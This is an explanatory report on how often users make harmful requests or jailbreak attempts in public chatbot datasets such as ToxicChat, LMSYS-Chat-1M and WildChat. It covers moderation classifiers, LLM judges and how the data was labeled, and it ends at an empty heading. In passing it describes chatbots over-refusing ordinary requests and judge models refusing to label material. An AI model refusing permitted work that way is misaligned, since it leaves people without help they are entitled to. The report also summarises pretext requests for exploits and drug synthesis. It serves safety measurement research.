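# Jailbreak and harmful-request rates in public chatbot conversation datasets

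## The datasets and how they were collected

Public chatbot conversation datasets are downloadable collections of real exchanges between people and language models. The best known are ToxicChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and the several copies of ShareGPT. Companies with large chatbots mostly keep their logs private, so outsiders use these datasets to measure how often users make harmful requests (requests for content or help that a stated policy rules out), how often they attempt jailbreaks (messages written to make the model drop its restrictions), how often those attempts work, and how often the chatbot refuses. Published rates range from well under 1% to over a third. Some of that spread reflects differences in who used each service, and a good deal of it comes from studies counting different things under similar names.

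A conversation is an exchange between a user and a chatbot, from the first message to the last. A turn is a single message from either side, although some of the papers use the word for a message and its reply together.

### ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Two of the four corpora come from one website run by LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from UC Berkeley, UC San Diego and other universities. The group's launch post, *Vicuna* (30 March 2023), introduced a free online demo of Vicuna-13B, a chatbot the group had made by further training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations from ShareGPT. The group later added Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers side by side.

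*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a random sample of opening user messages from the demo's first two weeks, 30 March to 12 April 2023. Removing noise, personal information and the few non-English messages left 10,166 messages. Users stayed anonymous. A notice on the site told them that the service collected their dialogue data and "reserves the right to distribute it" under a Creative Commons license.

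LMSYS-Chat-1M is a larger dataset from the same site, containing one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report that the conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses. The site was free and needed no registration, but visitors had to accept terms of use, which the researchers treat as consent to release the conversations. Vicuna-13B, the default model, accounts for 490,712 conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4 and 2,241 for Claude 2. Figures for the whole dataset therefore mostly reflect how people used open models with little or no safety training, and much less how the commercial chatbots of 2023 behaved.

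The two datasets are not independent evidence because they share a service and a group of users. Their collection periods overlap in early April, and Lin and colleagues refer readers to LMSYS-Chat-1M for more conversations of the same kind. Similar rates in both would be closer to a repeat measurement of the same users than to a replication.

These datasets may also be missing the same kinds of messages. At launch, LMSYS used OpenAI's moderation tool to filter out inappropriate user inputs. If blocked messages were never logged, rates from this service are too low, and messages that the tool catches are the most likely to be missing.

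### WildChat and ShareGPT

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes WildChat as offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for the user's chat history. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demos. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to go through two consent screens, which were much more explicit than a terms-of-use page. The first screen explained what the service would collect and that the team might publish it. The second, a pop-up, asked again for consent, this time only to publication.

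Collection for the first release of WildChat ran from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 and produced 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. (One passage of the paper gives 1,009,245, apparently by mistake, since the table and the description of the data processing both have the higher number.) About three quarters of the conversations ran on GPT-3.5, in part because the team suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money. The server logged each request separately, with the conversation so far attached, so the team reconstructed the conversations by matching text, IP addresses and browser details.

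The service kept running, and the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* lists 4,743,336 conversations up to the end of July 2025. More than half of them are with GPT-4o, and 122,921 are with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models.

The information recorded in a dataset limits what researchers can study with it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to study how users react to refusals. The LMSYS release has no dates or user identifiers, so researchers can't track changes over the five months or tell whether a hundred conversations came from a hundred people or one. WildChat has timestamps and hashed IP addresses, which are scrambled codes that show when an address returns without revealing it. Repeat visits can make a percentage of conversations very different from a percentage of people. In Kireyev's largest WildChat sample, which consists of GPT-4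 Turbo conversations with some sign of risky content, 92.9% of conversations came from an address that appears more than once in the sample.

ShareGPT was a website where people published their own ChatGPT conversations by link. This makes it a shared-link corpus, whereas the other three datasets are logs of what people typed into a service. Users chose what to share and presumably left most of what they had typed unpublished. More than one ShareGPT dataset exists. LMSYS gathered about 70,000 conversations through the site's public interfaces to train Vicuna, removed some as inappropriate or low in quality, and announced no plan to release the set. The copy that Zhao and colleagues compared with WildChat has 94,145 conversations, and 92% of its exchanges are in English. Later shared-link collections, including ShareChat and *sharetrawl*, cover several chatbots.

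Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Zhao and colleagues expect that WildChat's users were disproportionately people in IT and members of the Reddit communities where links to the chatbot circulated. They add that anonymity may have drawn people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration.

### How a moderation classifier produces a flag

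Most of the large counts come from moderation classifiers, which are programs that score a text in each of several categories, such as sexual content, hate or violence. They flag a text if it scores above a threshold in any category.

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to its Moderation API, illustrates scoring and flagging with a frame from a war film (the tool takes images as well as text). On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool scores the frame 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not flag.

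A flag reflects the wording of a message, not the user's intent, so the tool can flag a novelist's fight scene and miss a politely worded request for something dangerous. OpenAI warns that the tool may even flag a refusal if it discusses the harmful thing being refused. The company also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the tool, so the same text can get a different score in a later year, and two studies that both report "OpenAI moderation" may have used different versions of the model.

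Two other classifiers of this type, Detoxify and Perspective API, come up often. Detoxify is a free program from the company Unitary, trained on online comments. Researchers choose its threshold, and Zhao and colleagues set it at 0.1. According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the multilingual version covers seven languages. These don't include Chinese, which makes up 13% of the exchanges in WildChat. Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw, also scores comments for toxicity. Lin and colleagues used it to set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, which cut the human readers' work by about 60%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun those scores.

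Newer tools are language models themselves. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) classifies either the user's message or the chatbot's reply using a list of risk categories included in its input, and researchers can replace the list. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain why a reply's harmfulness doesn't determine whether it is a refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), a correct answer and a mistaken lecture about violence are both harmless, but only the lecture is a refusal.

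WildGuard is a less independent check on these corpora than it appears, because its training data include prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat with harm labels from the OpenAI Moderation API. These prompts make up only 1,888 of roughly 87,000 items, but WildGuard has learned some of the API's labeling patterns from them.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model used to label conversations. The researcher gives the model a definition and the text of a conversation, and asks for an answer in a fixed format. This method is cheap, and researchers can use it to count things for which no ready-made classifier exists. Kireyev used GPT-5.4 mini to label whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal, at a cost of about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

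Models used as judges may refuse to classify harmful material. When Zheng and colleagues asked several models to sort toxic messages into categories, Llama-2-7B-chat refused almost every time and Claude 2 refused some of the time. More recently, OpenAI's content filter rejected some of Kireyev's calls to the judge, so Kireyev used WildGuard for those conversations instead. The two tools agreed on 89% of the replies that both labeled, but 11% disagreement is high for a phenomenon that occurs in a few percent of conversations.

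A judge's measured accuracy depends on the labels it is compared with, and people do not fully agree on those labels either. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 pairs of prompt and reply. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful replies. In a separate check of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority vote 95% of the time for refusals, 92% for harmful requests and 82% for harmful replies.

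### Prevalence, precision and recall

The share of items that a tool flags can differ from the share that have the property, and prevalence, precision and recall help describe the difference. Suppose 50 of 1,000 user messages are harmful requests, and a classifier flags 40 messages, 30 of them correctly. The prevalence, or true share, is 5%. The precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful requests, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The classifier flags 4% of all messages, which is close to the prevalence because the 10 false alarms offset half of the 20 misses.

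Now lower the threshold. The classifier flags 150 messages and finds 45 of the 50 harmful ones. Recall rises to 90%, precision falls to 30%, and the flagged share jumps to 15%. The users have not changed at all. The general relation is

flagged share = prevalence × recall ÷ precision,

so anyone who knows a tool's precision and recall on a particular kind of text can work back from the flags to an estimate of the true share. Without those two numbers a flagged share could lie on either side of the truth.

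In practice, precision can be much higher than recall. On the human-labeled part of ToxicChat's test set, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. Perspective, at the recommended threshold of 0.7, had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%. At OpenAI's values, the tool would flag about one message for every seven toxic ones (own calculation). However, the Vicuna demo was itself filtering inputs with OpenAI's tool. If the log omitted the messages that the tool caught, its measured recall would be too low.

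### Which releases keep the flagged conversations

Zheng and colleagues removed conversations containing personal information from LMSYS-Chat-1M but deliberately kept the unsafe ones. They included OpenAI's moderation output for every message. ToxicChat also keeps its toxic messages, which are the purpose of the dataset. The extended WildChat has two versions, and confusing them can easily lead to wrong figures.

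| Release | Period | Models | Size | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | Vicuna | 10,166 first user messages | Kept |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 25, about half Vicuna-13B | 1,000,000 conversations | Kept |
| WildChat, as in the 2024 paper | April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 1,039,785 conversations | Kept |
| WildChat-4.8M-Full | To 31 July 2025 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini, o1 models | 4,743,336 conversations | Kept, except "sexual/minors" |
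| WildChat-4.8M | To 31 July 2025 | As above | The unflagged part of the Full version | Removed |
| ShareGPT | Varies by copy | ChatGPT | About 94,000 conversations in one copy | Varies by copy |

The open version, WildChat-4.8M, leaves out everything that either OpenAI's tool or Detoxify flagged, so its flagged share is zero by construction. A count of harmful requests there covers only what both tools missed, which makes the count meaningless as a rate for WildChat's users. Applicants for the Full version must give a detailed reason, and the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* says that "for research purposes" is not enough. The Full version is also incomplete, because the maintainers deleted all 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's tool had flagged for sexual content involving minors, or 1.3% of the original 4,804,190 (own calculation).

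The filtered release is mostly clean, which suits it to testing whether a model refuses too many everyday requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100,000 prompts from WildChat-4.8M to test this for Beam, a new open-weight model, and notes that toxic prompts are missing from the source, though some harmful ones may remain. Kireyev used the Full version instead, because the flagged conversations supply most of the cases in which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. One of the two samples drawn from it contains only conversations with a moderation score above 0.01. A refusal rate from that sample would overstate the rate for WildChat as a whole, and one from the filtered release would understate it.

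## Content flagged by automatic moderation tools

Moderation classifiers can score every message in a million conversations, but their flags depend on wording and don't show what the user wanted. The category names can also mislead. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) compares OpenAI's flags with a list of word patterns for hostility toward the chatbot, such as insults, threats and orders to ignore earlier instructions. It uses the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has 777,453 conversations and about 1.5 million user turns. An LLM judge reviewed 223 user turns that OpenAI's tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that matched none of the patterns, and found hostility aimed at the chatbot in only 18 (8.1%). Most of the others asked the chatbot to write something toxic, such as racist jokes. Including the turns that both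 methods marked, only about 13% of harassment and hate flags point to a user attacking the chatbot (own calculation).

Missed content is harder to measure because reviewers can't read a million unflagged conversations. Zheng and colleagues built a deliberately hard test from 110 messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of these, 25 were harmless, and the other 85 were toxic messages that one version of OpenAI's moderation tool had failed to flag. The next version of the tool scored 0.36 on F1 when sorting the messages into categories, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Because the researchers chose toxic messages that the tool had already missed, the test doesn't measure what share of all toxic messages the tool misses, but it does show that another model could recognize some of them.

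### WildChat's 2024 release

Zhao and colleagues ran both Detoxify and OpenAI's tool on WildChat. These are the shares of turns that each tool flagged:

| | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot turns | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

The two tools flagged similar shares of user turns, but often not the same turns. Of the turns flagged by at least one tool, only 36% were flagged by both (own calculation). A paper could therefore correctly report the share of "toxic" user turns in WildChat as 3.7%, 6%, 8% or 10.5%, depending on whether it counts turns flagged by both tools, by one particular tool, or by either. The overlap also provides a way to estimate how many toxic turns both tools missed.

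Detoxify flags user turns about twice as often as chatbot turns, while OpenAI's tool flags the two at similar rates. One likely reason is that Detoxify was trained on online comments and reacts to swearing and insults, which ChatGPT seldom produces. OpenAI's tool has a separate category for sexual content, so it can also flag explicit scenes that a chatbot writes without swearing or insults. Sexual content is by far the largest category in WildChat, at 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged.

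The share is higher when the unit is a whole conversation, because WildChat's maintainers treat a conversation as toxic if either tool flags any message in it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, counted 837,989 conversations in the version of WildChat that excludes flagged ones. The full 2024 dataset has 1,039,785, so the tools flagged about 19.4% of conversations (own calculation). The true figure may be slightly lower, since the maintainers may have dropped whole conversations when they removed some personal information after release.

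WildChat conversations average 2.54 exchanges, each made up of a user message and its reply. Given the turn-level rates in the table, a flagged conversation contains a little over two flagged messages on average (own calculation). Flags cluster because someone writing an explicit story sends several messages about it and gets several replies.

The rate also varies by language. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports 94,870 flagged conversations out of 573,453, or 16.5%, in the English part of the 2024 release. That leaves about 107,000 flagged conversations among roughly 466,000 in other languages, or 23% (own calculation). Users writing in other languages may have asked for more sexual or violent material, but Detoxify's errors on Chinese, which it doesn't support, could also explain part of the difference.

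### LMSYS-Chat-1M

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 54,427 of the million conversations (5.4%) contain at least one message that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. Zheng and colleagues break these conversations down by category. The percentages below were calculated for this report and add up to more than 100% because a conversation can fall into several categories.

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged conversations |
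|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62.4% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 38.9% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17.5% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 6.6% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 1.6% |

These counts include the chatbots' messages. Zeng and colleagues looked only at users' English messages and found that 3.65% were flagged, including 2.58% for sexual content and 1.10% for harassment or hate. Opening messages were flagged somewhat more often than later ones (4.03% against 3.25%), so many of these users already had the flagged material in mind when they started the conversation.

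The models differ widely, even though the categories are stable overall. The next table uses counts from Zheng and colleagues for seven of the 25 models, with shares calculated for this report. They call these conversations jailbreak "attempts", although the only criterion is that a user message was flagged.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
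| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |

Vicuna-33B handled 3% of the site's conversations, and more than a fifth of those contain a flagged user message, an unusually high rate. The rate for Vicuna-13B, a smaller model from the same family, is 3.2%. Vicuna-13B was the site's default, so it received many casual visitors, whereas people had to choose Vicuna-33B or get it in a random pairing. A small number of people who liked Vicuna-33B for explicit roleplay could have produced most of its flags, but the release has no user identifiers with which to check this.

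Zeng and colleagues tested a version of this explanation using harassment and hate flags. They separated each user's opening message, written before the model had replied, from the messages that followed a reply. The difference between models appeared mostly in the opening messages, of which between 0.20% and 7.03% were flagged, depending on the model, compared with 0.34% to 2.26% of later messages. If some models provoked hostility, the difference should have appeared mostly in the later messages. Part of the spread came from people pasting the same text repeatedly, as only 291,112 of the 775,572 opening messages were distinct. With the duplicates removed, the highest rate was still about 15 times the lowest.

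So the models mostly differed in who used them. The release doesn't mark which conversations came from random pairings, where visitors couldn't choose the model, so the test can't exclude visitors who did choose and may have tailored their messages to a model's reputation. The test also covers only harassment and hate, while most flags in this dataset are for sexual content. Still, a table of flags by model is weak evidence about the models themselves.

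### Comparing the corpora

Zhao and colleagues also used OpenAI's tool to compare WildChat with earlier datasets. It flagged 0.16% of user turns in ShareGPT, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, about twice the LMSYS rate. The shares of flagged conversations, 19.4% for WildChat and 5.4% for LMSYS, differ nearly fourfold, but comparing them is less useful because WildChat's share also includes everything that Detoxify flagged.

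The LMSYS figure comes from only 1,000 sampled examples. If these were conversations of average length, they contained about 2,000 user turns, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 2.3% to 3.8% (own calculation). The real uncertainty is wider because flags cluster within conversations. Zeng and colleagues counted 3.65% in the whole English part, which is within the calculated range, so the small sample doesn't seem to have distorted the figure much.

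The difference is smaller for chatbot turns, with 4.12% flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.18% in WildChat. Chatbots were flagged more often than users in the LMSYS sample but less often in WildChat. This fits the models involved, since most LMSYS conversations were with open models that had little safety training, while ChatGPT refused some of WildChat users' requests. But the LMSYS sample is so small that chance could partly explain why chatbots were flagged more often than users there.

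It is less clear why WildChat's users were flagged more often. LMSYS's input filter may have kept some of the worst messages out of its log. WildChat also lacked the usage limits of a normal ChatGPT account, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have drawn people who wanted to test the model's boundaries with explicit or prohibited content.

Few people publish their erotica under a link, but that alone can't explain ShareGPT's very low rate of 0.16%. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered shared links from five chatbot services, and OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of the user turns. That is close to the LMSYS rate and about 18 times the ShareGPT rate.

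### Sexual content and fiction

Most of the flagged material in WildChat is fiction. Gupta and colleagues used an LLM judge to find requests for fiction in the English conversations of the 2024 release, defining fiction broadly to include roleplay, fan fiction, erotica and "what if" scenarios. The judge classified 195,271 of these conversations, or 34%, as fiction. On 300 conversations the researchers had labeled by hand, its precision was 97% and its recall 94%.

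Fiction conversations account for 67,744 of the 94,870 flagged ones, about 71% (own calculation). The tools flagged 35% of the fiction conversations and 7% of the rest (own calculation). Fiction makes up an even larger share of the conversations that the judge labeled sexually explicit, at 52,231 of 57,724.

Whether a conversation flagged for sexual content contains a harmful request depends on the policy applied. A sex scene between two adult characters breaks some companies' rules but not others', and it gets the same flag either way. A large part of WildChat's flagged share therefore reflects demand for explicit stories rather than requests for help with weapons, fraud or drugs.

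Moderation flags also miss many requests for erotic or explicit content. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) looked for story requests in the 2025 release and found that many prompts in the supposedly non-toxic part were erotic or explicit, as earlier researchers had noticed.

Gupta and colleagues estimated that 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some of these users asked for variations on a single story for months. To identify users, the researchers grouped IP addresses that seemed to belong to the same person, matching very similar prompts from the same region. When they kept one conversation per user, fiction's share of the English data fell from 34% to 7.1%.

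If fiction and other conversations kept their flag rates of 35% and 7%, a WildChat sample with one conversation per user would have a flagged share of about 9% instead of 16.5% (own calculation). This estimate is rough because the heaviest users may also have written the most explicit stories, but it suggests that a typical user was much less likely to produce flagged text than the 16.5% figure implies.

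The LMSYS data have a similar problem with repeated text. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, 37.4% of the flagged user turns were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn.

### The 2025 WildChat release

The share of flagged conversations is much higher in the extended WildChat. The Full version has 4,743,336 conversations, and Suh and colleagues report 3,199,860 in the version without the flagged ones. The difference of 1,543,476 is 32.5% of the total (own calculation). Adding back the 60,854 conversations that the maintainers deleted for sexual content involving minors would raise the share to 33.4% (own calculation).

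The figure of "over a third" can arise as the share of conversations in which at least one of two moderation programs flagged at least one message, whether written by the user or the chatbot. It is easy to misread as the share of people who asked for something harmful.

The extended release also contains conversations from the 2024 release, so its overall flagged rate understates the increase among newer conversations. If it contains all of the 2024 conversations, about 36% of those added since May 2024 were flagged, compared with 19.4% of the earlier ones (own calculation).

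Comparing the model counts on the dataset cards of the two versions gives a flagged share for each model (own calculation):

| Model | Approximate share of conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% |
| o1-mini | 5% |

*Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times, points out that WildChat's users chatted with one model at a time. Each conversation can therefore be assigned to a single model, but the table doesn't rank the models by safety. The service offered different models in different periods, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations come largely from the first year. Its 19% is almost the same as the share for the whole 2024 release. The low figure for o1-mini may simply mean that people used this reasoning model for coding and mathematics problems and wrote their stories with other models.

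### Why the flagged share rose

Much of the gap between the 10.46% flagged in WildChat and the 32.5% flagged in the later release arises because the first is a share of user turns and the second is a share of conversations. This can't explain the rise from 19.4% to 32.5%, since both of those figures are shares of conversations and were measured with the same two tools.

A change in the tools is a more plausible explanation, because OpenAI keeps updating its moderation model. The two releases allow a partial test. Suh and colleagues removed duplicates from both unflagged versions and compared them. Of the 826,319 conversations left from the 2024 version, 758,979 were also in the later one, so about 8% had disappeared (own calculation).

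An updated moderation tool may have contributed to the rise, but it doesn't account for all of it. If a newer moderation model had flagged every one of the missing conversations, the flagged share would have been about 26% for the 2024 conversations and about 34% for the newer ones, which still leaves a gap of eight percentage points (own calculation). Some of the missing conversations probably disappeared for other reasons, such as the removal of personal information. GPT-3.5 Turbo's steady 19% also suggests that the tools treated the older conversations much as before.

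The evidence is incomplete, but it points against the explanation that conversations grew longer and so gave the tools more messages to flag. Yan and colleagues report an average of 1.61 exchanges per conversation in the unflagged 2025 release, compared with 2.54 in the whole 2024 dataset. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the flagged conversations left out of the 2025 release are disproportionately long. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, avoided this problem by following the unflagged version over time, and found that the number of user messages per conversation fell slightly up to September 2024. Neither study covers the flagged conversations, and only users of the Full release can check their length.

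User messages became much longer, averaging about 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the 2024 dataset and 1,993 in the unflagged 2025 release. A long message has more places where a classifier might find something objectionable, and a single passage in a pasted document or story draft could trigger a flag. Comparing the flag rates of messages of similar length from the two periods could test this explanation.

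Users also asked for help with writing more often. Hicke and Tomlinson, who used an LLM judge to classify what users wanted, found that requests to write or edit text rose from 22.8% of conversations at the start of the data to 55.3% in September 2024. This could have brought more erotica, but a shift toward fiction alone would have to be very large to explain the rise in the flagged share. At the flag rates in the English 2024 data, fiction would need to make up about 92% of conversations to bring the overall flagged share to 32.5% (own calculation). Deshmukh and colleagues classed only 10.8% of the English prompts they examined in the Full release as story requests, though they used a narrower definition than Gupta and colleagues and left out prompts of fewer than 20 words.

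Their count of explicit prompts is even harder to reconcile with the flags. An LLM judge labeled 43.5% of the story prompts explicit, but only 8.5% of WildChat prompts in general, even though its definition covered fetish content and body humor as well as sex. In the 2024 data, the judge used by Gupta and colleagues had labeled 10% of English conversations explicit. The 8.5% counts prompts and the 10% counts conversations, which have more chances to qualify when they contain several prompts. Even so, neither figure suggests that explicit English requests rose along with the flags.

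If explicit requests in English didn't increase much, the additional flags must come from elsewhere, possibly from other languages, chatbot replies, non-sexual categories, or false alarms on very long messages. Researchers can separate these sources using the scores in the Full release, but not using the published totals.

Automated use has changed the dataset more visibly than anything else. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in traffic from September 2024 onward, apparently from people using the free chatbot as a back end for their own software. They defined a template as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations, and found templates in 39% of the unflagged release. The most common template, which sets up a playful chat persona for a gaming group, appears in 200,698 conversations. Suh and colleagues dropped English conversations whose opening message contained a frequently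 repeated phrase, which removed 76% of the later conversations and 36% of the earlier ones (own calculation).

These templates are all in the unflagged part, so they lower the flagged share. Removing templated conversations from the whole dataset would raise that share unless more than 39% of the flagged conversations were templated too. If none were, the share would be 44% (own calculation). But scripts can also send sexual material or text that triggers false alarms. If all the conversations from a single operation the size of the gaming persona were flagged, they would account for more than four percentage points of the flagged share (own calculation). Counting each template once in both parts of the release would show whether templates raise or lower the flagged share overall.

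Repeat users could have a similar influence, as they did in the first year, but they are harder to identify in the later data. The 2024 release has 204,736 IP addresses and about five conversations per address. The unflagged 2025 release has 1,833,730 addresses, according to Yan and colleagues, and fewer than two conversations per address (own calculation). The additional addresses may not all be new visitors, because the number of addresses jumps during the same spikes as the templated traffic, and a script that changes its address can look like thousands of people. Deshmukh and colleagues also found near-identical story prompts under different addresses and merged those addresses into single inferred users. Keeping one conversation per address would therefore control for repeat users reasonably well in the 2024 release but poorly in data from after September 2024. Grouping similar prompts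 first would work better.

The newer models may also have written explicit or violent text more readily, which would raise the flagged share even if users asked for the same things. The method that Zeng and colleagues applied to LMSYS-Chat-1M would help distinguish these explanations. A rise in flags on opening messages would suggest that the users or the moderation tools had changed, because no model had replied yet. If flags rose only on replies, and the opening messages were of the same kind and length, the change would more likely be in the models.

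## Harmful requests as judged by people and by language models

Moderation flags are based on a message's wording, so they can't show how many messages are harmful requests. To count those, a person or a language model has to read each message and decide whether it asks for something a stated policy prohibits.

Many datasets label both offensive language and harmful requests as "toxic". *TaeBench* (2024), a paper about examples for testing toxicity detectors, has annotators label a prompt toxic if it contains or requests toxic material. Annotators must follow this definition even if their own differs, and the instructions give a request for non-explicit sex advice as an example of a toxic prompt.

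ToxicChat's label also covers both offensive language and harmful requests. Lin and colleagues took their definitions from research on offensive social media posts, and included sexism, hate speech and "some other undesired content". An insult fits this description more easily than a polite request for help with fraud or hacking does, so ToxicChat's toxicity rate could be higher or lower than the rate of harmful requests.

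### Hard cases

Some policies allow explicit fiction about adults and others rule it out. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable language models' verdicts are, uses a policy based on WildGuard's annotation guidelines. The policy puts explicit sexual content in the same harmful category as hate speech and makes no exception for fiction. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary of the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. This summary rules out erotic writing, including explicit love scenes, but allows non-graphic mentions of consensual sex. It also allows characters to do bad things if that serves the story, such as committing a murder in a crime novel.

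The MLCommons summary allows the kind of general information about drugs that search engines return, but rules out help with making or selling them. Asking how a drug affects the brain is therefore fine, but claiming to be curious doesn't make a more detailed request acceptable. In one exchange that Suleymanov and colleagues reviewed, the user claimed to be curious, as a researcher, about how fentanyl is made. The reviewers judged the reply unsafe because it went well beyond common knowledge. They could read the reply, whereas someone who labels only the request has to guess whether the user wanted an overview or instructions for making the drug.

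An insult aimed at the chatbot isn't a harmful request, because it asks for nothing. It would still count as toxic under TaeBench's definition, and probably under ToxicChat's. But ToxicChat is likely to contain few such insults, because Lin and colleagues dropped messages of fewer than three words and used only opening messages, which users wrote before any reply could annoy them.

The messages that are hardest to judge look harmless but have a harmful purpose. In their release post for ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues give the example of a polite request to rank races by IQ. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar cases in WildChat. One user wanted to secretly gather information about a contact, such as when the contact was online. Another posed as the employer of a security consultant and asked for a list of browser exploits "so we can review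 and fix them".

The second user may have been telling the truth. Under the WildGuard-based policy, the judge should look for a harmful request hidden inside an innocent one, whereas under the MLCommons summary, the judge should assume good intentions in ambiguous cases. A judge following the WildGuard-based policy would therefore be more likely to count the message as harmful.

A message can also be partly harmful, which a yes-or-no label for the whole message can't show. One WildChat user asked how to make a small computer's storage last for decades and how to hide the device in case the police searched the house. Kim and colleagues expect a good reply to answer the first question and refuse the second.

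### How the ToxicChat researchers labeled messages

Four researchers did all the labeling instead of crowd workers because the messages might contain personal information. In a first trial, all four labeled the same 720 messages as toxic or not toxic, and a message counted as toxic if at least three of them labeled it that way. Their agreement was 96.11%, and 7.22% of the messages were toxic. During the trial they also noticed messages written to trick the chatbot, so they added a separate jailbreak label.

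The 96.11% agreement is high partly because almost all of the messages are harmless. Two people who each marked 7.22% of the messages as harmful at random would agree on 87% of them. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.71, assuming that the published figure is the average agreement between pairs of annotators (own calculation). This is higher than the 0.55 that the WildGuard paper reports for harmful requests in its test set, which includes many deliberately deceptive prompts.

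Because so few messages were toxic, the team looked for a way to avoid reading all of them. A very low score from either Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation tool reliably indicated a harmless message, though neither tool cleanly separated the toxic messages in the trial from the rest. The researchers tolerated an error of 1% in each band of scores. At that tolerance, Perspective could mark 61% of the trial messages as harmless and OpenAI's tool 40%, so they chose Perspective, with a cutoff of about 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1.

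Perspective then cleared 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages in the main round, and the researchers labeled the other 2,931. They later labeled 2,756 more by hand to enrich the test set. Removing messages unsuitable for release left 10,166.

Two annotators read each message in the main round, and the team discussed every conflict until they agreed. The team then used GPT-4 to search the messages labeled non-toxic for toxic ones the annotators had missed. This check could only raise the toxicity rate, since the paper describes no similar search for harmless messages labeled toxic by mistake.

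The final toxicity rate was 7.10%, or about 722 messages. Lin and colleagues say its similarity to the trial's 7.22% suggests that their labeling was relatively consistent. This is weak evidence because the trial had only 720 messages, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 5.3% to 9.1% (own calculation). Labelers could also arrive at the same rate in both rounds while applying quite different standards for which messages are toxic.

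### What the automatic clearing could have missed

In the trial, the cutoff would have cleared 1 of 48 toxic messages. (A rate of 7.22% implies 52 toxic messages, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Perspective would have cleared about 437 trial messages, so one miss among them suggests about 11 misses among the 4,668 it cleared in the main round. Adding these would raise the toxicity rate from 7.10% to about 7.2% (own calculation). An estimate based on one case is unreliable, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval still gives only about 60 missed messages and a rate of 7.7%.

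The clearing therefore had little effect on the overall rate, but it may have affected which kinds of toxic message the dataset contains. Perspective was trained on online comments, and a message that scores below 0.037 is unlikely to contain insults or swearing. Any toxic messages it cleared were probably requests that looked harmless. The annotators may have missed some of these in the trial too, in which case the true miss rate is higher than one in 48. The GPT-4 check could have caught some of them, but the paper describes it as a check on the annotators' mistakes and doesn't specify whether it included the messages Perspective had cleared.

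### Other published rates for ToxicChat

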